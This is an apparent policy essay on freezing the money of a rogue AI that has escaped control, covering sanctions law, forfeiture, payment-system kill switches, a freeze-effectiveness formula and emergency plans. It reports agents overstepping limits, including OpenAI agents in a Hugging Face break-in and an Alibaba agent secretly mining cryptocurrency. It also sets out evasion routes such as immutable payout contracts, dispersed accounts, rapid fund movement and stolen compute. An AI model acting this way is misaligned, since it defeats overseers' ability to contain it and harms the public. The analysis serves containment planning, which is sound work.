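The *Van Loon* case is the closest a court has come to deciding whether sanctions can reach software acting on its own. It concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum network that hide where cryptocurrency comes from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If thousands of people use the same pool, an observer can hardly tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

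In August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, to launder stolen money. The listing covered "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on a blockchain. At least twenty of these could not be changed, because the developers had permanently given up their power to alter or remove them in a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

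Six users sued. One of them had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without revealing his identity to Russian hackers. The six lost in the district court, but in November 2024 the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in their favour.

The court reasoned that the emergency act lets the president block property, and that property is something a person can own. An owner can normally keep others from using a thing, but nobody can keep anyone from using the unchangeable programs, so the court concluded that nobody can own them. The Treasury argued that its definition of property includes contracts and services. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and these programs have no operator who could agree to anything. It also found that the programs were tools for providing a service, not a service themselves.

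The district court had compared the programs to a vending machine. The appeals court pointed out that a vending machine's owner can unplug it. The appeals court added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, because the programs kept running.

The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could list or whether it had an "interest" in the programs, and both questions matter for an AI. An AI acting alone has no members, whereas Tornado Cash had human token holders who could vote on some of its features. If a court found that even Tornado Cash was not an entity, the government could hardly list an AI under its own name.

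In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list and argued that the case was over. The district court disagreed, and in April it ruled that the listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The appeals court's reading of the law binds only courts in its three states, so a court in New York or California could still decide differently.

### Why a wallet with a key is different

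Whoever holds the secret key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can keep everyone else from spending the coins. That makes the coins property, unlike the *Van Loon* programs, which no one could keep others from using. The coins remain property even if an AI holds the key. To freeze them, the government would still have to show that a foreigner has an interest in them. It could then order exchanges and American businesses to refuse the coins, but it could not stop the AI from sending them to someone else.

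An AI could try to exploit the ruling by locking its coins in an unchangeable program that pays a server company $1,000 a day and never returns the rest. Willett wrote that nobody controls the ether in Tornado Cash's pools, so a court might likewise decide that nobody owns the locked coins until the program pays them out. But the server company is a legal person, and officials could forbid it to accept the payments.

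### A lawsuit against the money

In civil forfeiture, the US government sues the property instead of a person, which is why one case is called *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. The government doesn't have to know who owns the property.

Agents first show a judge probable cause to link the property to a crime, which means a reasonable basis for believing in the link, well short of proof. The judge can then issue a seizure warrant without warning anyone, often within a day. Afterwards the government announces the seizure so that people can claim the property. If someone does, the government must prove that its case is more likely true than not, and an innocent owner can get the property back. A contested case can take years, and the money stays blocked during that time.

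The US government used forfeiture law to recover part of the ransom after a ransomware attack closed Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, in May 2021. The company paid the hackers about 75 bitcoin. A month later the FBI seized 63.7 of them, worth about $2.3 million, under a warrant that named a bitcoin address but no suspect. The warrant would have had little effect if the FBI had not already had the key to that address.

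Forfeiture depends on a crime, and most crimes require a human being who intended to do something wrong. If an AI stole money without anyone intending it to, a person claiming the money could argue that no crime took place. Prosecutors might instead charge someone who lied to a bank to open the account. Money that the AI earned honestly, such as by writing software, usually could not be forfeited unless someone broke the law in handling it.

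Britain has a similar tool with a lower threshold. A magistrate can freeze a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet held with a firm for up to two years. The police need only reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or that someone intends to use it for such conduct. That would cover money that an AI had earned legally but a human helper planned to spend on a cyberattack. If only the AI planned the attack, a court would first have to decide whether an AI counts as "someone".

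### Orders against unknown persons

A victim can also ask a court to freeze assets without the government's involvement. English courts have issued worldwide freezing orders against "persons unknown" since 2017. The claimant describes the defendants by what they did and serves the order on the banks and exchanges that hold the money.

In 2019 hackers locked a Canadian insurance company's computers. The company's insurer paid the hackers about $950,000 in bitcoin, and investigators traced most of the coins to the exchange Bitfinex. About two months after the payment, the High Court in London ordered the unknown holders not to move those coins. The judge first had to decide that bitcoin was property, which was then uncertain in English law.

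To get a freezing order, a claimant must show a serious case to try and a real risk that the money will disappear. A judge can hear an urgent application the same day without telling the defendant. The claimant must usually promise to compensate anyone the order wrongly harms, which may deter a small business from applying. American courts are stricter and generally will not freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment to secure a claim for damages, but they can protect specific money that the claimant says was stolen.

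A court that makes an order against unknown persons assumes that some person exists. If an AI alone controlled the account, the order's description might fit nobody. This may matter little at first, because the exchange must obey the order whoever its customer is, but it could matter later if a judge had to decide who had received proper notice of the case.

The victim also has to prove where the money went. In one English case, a man who had lost about £2.5 million in cryptocurrency to fraudsters won early orders, but in 2024 he lost at trial against an exchange in Thailand because he could not prove that his coins had reached the account there.

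### Whom can Britain, the EU and the UN list?

British ministers can list individuals, companies, organisations and groups if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the target has done something the sanctions cover. In an urgent case, they can copy a listing by the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia for 56 days, and extend it once for another 56.

British law allows ministers to sanction people by description when it is impractical to name them all. They could in theory sanction "everyone who operates" a certain AI system. But a reasonable person must be able to tell who fits the description, and a bank usually couldn't tell which of its customers operate the system.

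The EU can put people, companies, groups and "non-State entities" on its sanctions list. Nobody has tested whether software could be a non-State entity. All member states must agree to a listing, and EU courts will later check whether it has a solid enough factual basis. The EU's cyber sanctions cover attacks that use computers outside the EU, so if an AI escaped from a laboratory in Paris and attacked through servers in Brazil, the EU could treat the attack as an external threat. An American president could make a similar argument, but could freeze the money only if a foreign government or person had an interest in it.

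UN sanctions lists contain individuals and entities, and sanctions committees normally add names by consensus. The Security Council could pass a resolution that defined a new kind of target, such as assets under an AI's control. Each country would still have to turn the resolution into an order its banks could follow.

| Measure | What officials or victims must show | Likely time to block the money |
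|---|---|---|
| American sanctions listing | Substantial evidence, if someone challenges it in court | Hours once officials have a name and a legal basis |
| American seizure warrant | Probable cause of a link to a crime | About a day; the final ruling may take years |
| English freezing order | A serious case and a risk that the money will disappear | Same day if urgent |
| British account or wallet freezing order | Reasonable grounds to suspect a link to unlawful conduct | Days, sometimes less |
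| British sanctions listing | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Days, or faster if copied from an ally |
| EU sanctions listing | A solid factual basis | Days in a crisis, otherwise weeks |
| UN sanctions listing | Usually reasonable grounds, plus political agreement | Days to weeks |

The times are rough estimates based on how these procedures work with human targets. They don't include the time needed to find the account and collect the evidence.

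These tools cover stolen money fairly well, because a victim can sue and prosecutors can look for a crime. The largest gap is money that an escaped American system has earned legally through an American company. If the developer claims the money under Fagan's reasoning, the bank can hold it while a court decides. But if somebody downloaded the model from a public website, the developer might not have a good claim. The bank could still close or restrict the account under its own terms if the customer lied about who ran the company.

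### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a bill on AI systems that escape control, but it doesn't cover the systems' money. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop their systems. It would apply if a system cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

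The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to shut the system down or cut off its users after finding that a covered incident has happened. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown or gaining unauthorized access to its own model weights, the files needed to run it. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

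The bill gives the government no power over bank accounts, cryptocurrency or other assets. Where it mentions suspending an "account", it means a customer's access to the AI. A shutdown could still protect money indirectly, because a system that has stopped running cannot send payments. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, and investigators might use those records to find the bank accounts the system used.

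A shutdown order would do little to stop a copy running on someone else's servers, because the developer could not switch it off. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office on 3 January. He has some Republican support beyond his co-sponsor. Representative Brett Guthrie also backed a kill-switch requirement in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu is also in a stronger position since House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November.

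Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes a plan for official guidelines on tracking AI agents. The article mentions no power to freeze money in either proposal.

### Should AI agents be allowed to own assets?

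Some scholars propose changing the rule that AIs own nothing by giving them limited legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Leibo and colleagues argue that the threat of a fine could deter an AI that has property to lose. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, say that an AI that others can sue would need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

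The most useful part of these plans for freezing assets is the paperwork. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, the "A-corp". An A-corp would have to disclose its owners and prove its identity with a secret key, and a change of owner would take effect only after public registration. Investigators could look up the A-corp, and a government could name it in a freeze order. Brensing would place each AI's company under a holding company controlled by humans, who could shut it down. He says a trial with European companies is under development.

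Deterrence is a weaker argument. For a fine to change an AI's behaviour, soniafpearson writes, the AI must persist over time, value money and keep that money where a court can reach it. It is also unclear what the fine would punish, since an agent may be a short program that calls several different models. A $10 million judgment would do little to deter an agent with $10,000, because it can lose only what it has. The essay concludes that registration would mostly cover agents already inclined to obey the law, but would still have some value, since a rogue agent would pay more for computing power if lawful suppliers refused to serve it.

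Critics worry about responsibility. Lynn LoPucki has warned that people could use companies run by software to escape liability. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked how anyone could punish an AI that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An AI that was allowed to own money could lose it, but it still could not be imprisoned.

Governments have mostly moved away from giving AIs legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, but the EU later dropped the idea, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Several American states have considered laws that would bar AI personhood. Argentina is an exception. In mid-2026, President Javier Milei proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. If Argentina alone adopted such a law, an AI could own a company there and trade with countries that don't allow AIs to own companies. But that company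 would be a foreign owner under the US International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so its dollars would be easier to freeze than a Delaware company's.

The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would not require the law to recognize AIs as persons. An agent that no longer had a responsible human or company would lose its authority when its credential expired, and banks that had joined the registry would then refuse its payments. This would work somewhat like a freeze, but no official would have to find each account. It would not stop an agent that used a stolen credential or a bank outside the system.

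Legal ownership could also make a rogue AI's assets harder to freeze. An AI currently has no property rights to defend. If it legally owned its money, it could hire lawyers to challenge the freeze and ask a judge to release enough to pay them. It could also save openly for years before doing anything that gave a government grounds to act.

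## How far would a freeze weaken a rogue AI?

A freeze might not stop a rogue AI even if a government found the AI's accounts, had the legal power to block them and acted in time. The effect would depend on how much money the freeze missed and what the AI could do without money.

### Payments as a kill switch

Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, makes an optimistic case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025). The article appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, so it is not Bank policy.

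Denton points out that many proposals for controlling AI concern the chips needed to train a model. But a trained model can become much more capable if someone gives it tools, such as money. An AI with money can hire people, rent computers to run more copies of itself or buy advertising. Denton cites GPT-4, an OpenAI model that in 2023 hired a person through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

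He then argues that payments are unusually easy to control because a few banks, card networks and messaging systems handle most of them and can see and refuse transactions. Sanctions and money-laundering rules already rely on this. Denton writes that if AI agents come to depend on companies such as Visa, Swift and Stripe, withdrawing the agents' access "could serve as a de facto 'kill switch'". He thinks that an AI without access to finance could not act on a meaningful scale in today's economy. The controls would not have to be perfect, as long as they made harmful behaviour difficult enough.

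Denton proposes five powers. Suppose a family lets an AI agent buy its groceries. The family would have to register the agent's wallet, and payment companies would more tightly manage the software connections agents use to send them instructions. The wallet might have a limit of $500 a day or work only in food shops. If the agent suddenly tried to rent servers, the payment company would flag the transaction for review. In a high-risk situation, the authorities could use powers prepared in advance to deny agents service altogether.

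Only the last power resembles a freeze. The others limit what an agent can spend before anyone notices a problem, and they work even if the agent ignores its instructions. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. A $20 limit at the payment company would have blocked the purchase.

Limits would also slow a more dangerous agent. With a limit of $500 a day per wallet, an AI would need 96 wallets to pay the $48,000 a day that 1,000 rented chips cost, and each extra wallet would give investigators another chance to find it. But Denton wants to leave people's own accounts as free as they are now, so an AI that passed for a human customer would avoid the limits. His plan is therefore better at restraining agents that somebody has openly given money to than at stopping one that is already hiding.

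### Would cryptocurrency get round it?

An AI could keep its money as cryptocurrency in a self-custody wallet, where no custodian can block it. Marino and Juels point out that generally nobody can reverse a payment from such a wallet either.

Denton replies that most of what an AI would want to buy is still sold by people who want ordinary money. Suppose an AI has 20 bitcoin and wants to rent servers from a firm that accepts only dollars. It has to sell the bitcoin on an exchange, have the dollars sent to a bank account and pay the firm from there. An exchange used in this way is called an off-ramp. Both the exchange and the bank can stop the payment.

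If the server firm accepts bitcoin, the AI no longer needs an exchange, but the firm probably does, because it has to pay its staff and electricity bill in dollars. An exchange may refuse coins that came from an address on a sanctions list. The firm therefore has a reason to check where its customers' coins come from, if somebody has already connected the address with the AI.

Marino and Juels list several ways around off-ramps, including exchanges in countries with few rules and mixing services such as Tornado Cash. Two months after the Bybit theft, less than 4% of the stolen money had been frozen, and Denton's argument depends on off-ramps working better than that.

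As more suppliers accept stablecoins, an AI could pay them without buying dollars, so it might also need off-ramps less. But issuers such as Tether can block an address, which limits how much this would help. Denton expects even decentralised networks to develop a few large institutions that governments can pressure, and stablecoins are a good example so far.

Computing power may be harder to control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, describes networks through which people rent out their own graphics chips, sometimes for much less than cloud companies charge. According to the survey, these networks are likely to be cheaper for smaller jobs, such as running a finished model. Training a very large model on them is harder because the machines have to communicate over the public internet. A rogue AI could perhaps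 keep itself running by renting these chips with cryptocurrency, but it would have more difficulty building a stronger successor.

Some companies claim that an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet lets an agent act automatically but doesn't make it autonomous. The agent can pay without asking anyone, but its operators can still shut down the servers it runs on.

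This is convincing if the operators know where the agent is running and want to stop it. A rogue AI in the strict sense has escaped its operators, so someone would first have to find its servers. The same survey warns that combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". Ari Juels, who worked with Marino on the earlier paper, also worked on the survey, so the two papers are less opposed than they may seem.

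If servers are what matters most, a freeze can still help, because an AI that has left its developer's machines has to pay for new ones or steal them. When a payment fails, the server firm will usually switch the machine off, even if it doesn't know that its customer is an AI. An AI could guard against this by paying in advance. A server with eight chips, enough to run one copy of many large models, would cost about $140,000 a year at $2 an hour per chip.

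Some payments could continue even after the AI was shut down. Marino and Juels describe a smart contract that holds a reward and automatically pays whoever completes a task. If an AI put $100,000 into such a contract, neither blocking its wallet afterwards nor shutting it down would get the money back. The authorities could still forbid people from claiming the reward, but that would deter only those who feared being caught.

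### How much of the money would a freeze catch?

A simple formula shows how attribution, reach and speed combine:

**share frozen = share attributed × share within reach × share not yet moved**

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step. The allies knew who owned all of the Russian central bank's reserves, about 48% of the reserves were within their reach, and Russia moved almost none of that part between the invasion and the freeze. The freeze therefore caught about 1 × 0.48 × 1, or 48%, of the reserves.

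The table compares Russia with two hypothetical AI systems that have $10 million each. The figures for the AIs illustrate the formula and are not forecasts.

| | Russia's central bank | Slow AI with concentrated money (invented) | Fast AI with dispersed money (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total holdings | $630 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share attributed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share within reach | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
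| Share not yet moved | 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Share frozen | 48% | 68% | 6% |
| Amount frozen | About $300 billion | $6.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Amount left | About $330 billion | $3.2 million | $9.4 million |

The slow AI has earned its money over two years through three companies, whose accounts are mostly in New York and London. Investigators use its developer's records to connect $8 million to it. Banks that will obey the order hold $7.2 million of this. The AI pays its bills once a month and doesn't notice the investigation, so almost all of that $7.2 million is still there when the order arrives.

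The fast AI has spread its money over 200 bank accounts and wallets in many countries. Investigators connect $3 million to it, and half of that is at institutions that will obey a freeze order. But the AI notices when the first account stops working and moves most of the rest within minutes. The authorities freeze $600,000.

Excellent work on one factor cannot make up for failure on another. If investigators had traced all of the fast AI's money but the other two shares had stayed the same, they would have frozen only 20% of it.

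The factors also affect one another, so estimating them separately is risky. Suppose only 20% of the fast AI's money was at banks that obey freeze orders. Multiplying this by the 30% that investigators had attributed would suggest that a freeze could reach $600,000. But banks that obey such orders also tend to keep good records, so investigators may have found the money mainly through them. In that case, a freeze could reach as much as $2 million.

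Waiting gives investigators time to attribute more of the AI's money, but it also gives the AI time to move it. If the authorities had blocked all the fast AI's known accounts at once, before it moved anything, they would have caught 15% of its money. If they had instead investigated for another month and doubled the share attributed to 60%, while the AI moved away 60% of the money within their reach, they would have caught only 12%. An early freeze can also increase the share that investigators attribute later, because the records of a blocked account may lead to other accounts.

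### What can an AI do without the money?

The slow AI loses more than two-thirds of its money. The remaining $3.2 million would pay for 1,000 chips for about 66 days, compared with 208 days before the freeze. It would pay for a single server with eight chips for more than 20 years. A freeze of this size would seriously hinder an AI that was trying to expand, but would hardly threaten the survival of one that stayed small.

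The AI might also earn more money, but a freeze can interrupt that income. Customers within the freezing countries' jurisdiction can no longer legally pay a company on the sanctions list, and any money that reaches its blocked accounts stays there. The AI would have to find new customers under a new name. Losing income could hurt it more than losing its savings if it spent money as fast as it earned it.

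A rogue AI could also steal things it used to pay for. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a stranger's storage account without paying for it. Marino and Juels describe an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (use computing power to earn new coins). An AI that did this could fill a new wallet after the authorities blocked its old one.

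Theft is less dependable than renting, though. The owner of 1,000 stolen chips would lose $48,000 a day and would probably notice. An AI could instead take a little computing power from each of many home computers, but it would run slowly and lose some capacity whenever people switched off or updated their machines.

A rogue AI without money may still be able to get some human help, by tricking someone into a small favour or persuading a sympathiser to work for nothing. But somebody who installs machines every day for six months will normally expect wages. Physical goods are probably the hardest to get without money, since a factory will not ship 1,000 chips without payment.

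A freeze has less effect on things the AI already has, but it can still affect them. Suppose a company controlled by an AI owns a small data centre in Texas. If the United States blocked the company, the local power supplier could not keep selling it electricity without a licence. But a laptop holding a copy of the model in a helper's bedroom would keep running.

### Russia kept fighting

Even a very large freeze need not disable its target. The 2022 freeze of Russian reserves hampered Russia's defence of the rouble, but Russia was still fighting in Ukraine in November 2026, more than four years later.

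This is partly because Russia still earned money from the energy exports the allies allowed to continue. It could also pay its soldiers and arms factories in roubles, which it can create itself. The reserves mattered mainly for imports and the exchange rate.

Russia's survival doesn't prove that the freeze failed, because no one can say how the war would have gone without it. An AI would also be weaker than Russia in some ways, because it cannot tax anyone or print a currency that people must accept. But it could be much cheaper to keep running than a country at war. Russia needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the small AI in the example needs $140,000.

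### Do emergency plans include money?

Most published plans for stopping an AI that has escaped control say little about its finances. Gruetzemacher lists what such a system depends on, from data centres to power, but does not include money. He says there are at least five categories, so the list may be incomplete, but he mentions money only in a note, as something a powerful rogue AI may control.

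RAND, an American research organisation, published a plan by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Its main recommendations include tracking computing power, reporting incidents and preparing ways to contain a system quickly, but none concerns bank accounts or payments. According to the plan, containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. This seems a good reason to watch the AI's money as well.

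*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what people let an AI do in the first place, and recommends that developers give a system only the tools and permissions its task requires. One of its examples is the ability to open cloud accounts, which an AI could use to give itself more resources. The recommendations in Apollo Research's summary of the playbook include no financial measure, but the same principle would cover a wallet. A developer could ask whether an agent needs to spend money at all, and if so, limit the amount. This would be similar to Denton's spending limits, except that the developer would control them instead of the payment company.

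The tools that companies are building don't target money either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. They must then pause the agent unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A product from Salesforce, a business software company, blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. The American think tank CNAS has proposed chips that stop running without a valid licence. All three would act more directly on the AI or its computers than a freeze would.

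Governments have no ready plan that a freeze could fit into. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Those arrangements are meant to protect the financial system, but the officials who run them would be useful contacts for a freeze in several countries.

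Planners may have good reasons for leaving money out of their plans. An AI that can steal computing power may not need money, and blocking an account does not stop a program that is already running. Planners thinking about the worst cases will look first at servers and networks. But smaller cases are likely to come earlier, and an AI that still buys what it needs would be easier to slow down.

### When would a freeze be worth using?

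Gruetzemacher ranks responses by how much damage they would do. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Stronger ones shut down groups of data centres or parts of the internet, and the most extreme cut off electricity, which could endanger people who depend on medical equipment. Freezing named accounts would be near the mild end. A company whose accounts were frozen by mistake might miss a payroll, but the authorities could release the money within days.

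Governments could therefore reasonably freeze assets earlier, and on weaker evidence, than they could shut down a network. They could also keep the freeze in place for longer. Gruetzemacher warns that copies of an AI may lie dormant and start again once people relax their controls. No country could leave its internet off for years while investigators looked for every copy, but the Russian freeze has lasted almost five years with little harm to the governments that imposed it.

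A freeze would work best soon after an AI had escaped. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which such a system can act on its own but has not yet built up spare computers, and still relies on machines that people can identify. If it is renting those machines, a blocked payment could do it real harm. But this is also when investigators know least. OpenAI took nine days to discover its own agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and an escaped AI might copy itself in less time than that.

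A freeze would be too slow to stop an attack that lasts minutes, and almost useless against a system that runs entirely on stolen computers. In both cases the authorities would do better to disconnect machines and cancel credentials.

When an AI does rent servers, the order in which banks and server firms act matters. If a bank blocks its account first, the AI may notice the failed payment and copy itself elsewhere. If a server firm shuts it down first, another copy may empty the account. Investigators would do better to collect the bank records and find the servers quietly, then block the accounts and switch off the machines at the same moment. They might even let a small payment go through because it could lead them to a server they had missed.

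This would require banks, stablecoin issuers, cloud companies and police in several countries to keep a secret and act together. Officials could practise it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A similar exercise could give participants a list of suspicious accounts and servers and test how many they could block before the AI reacted.
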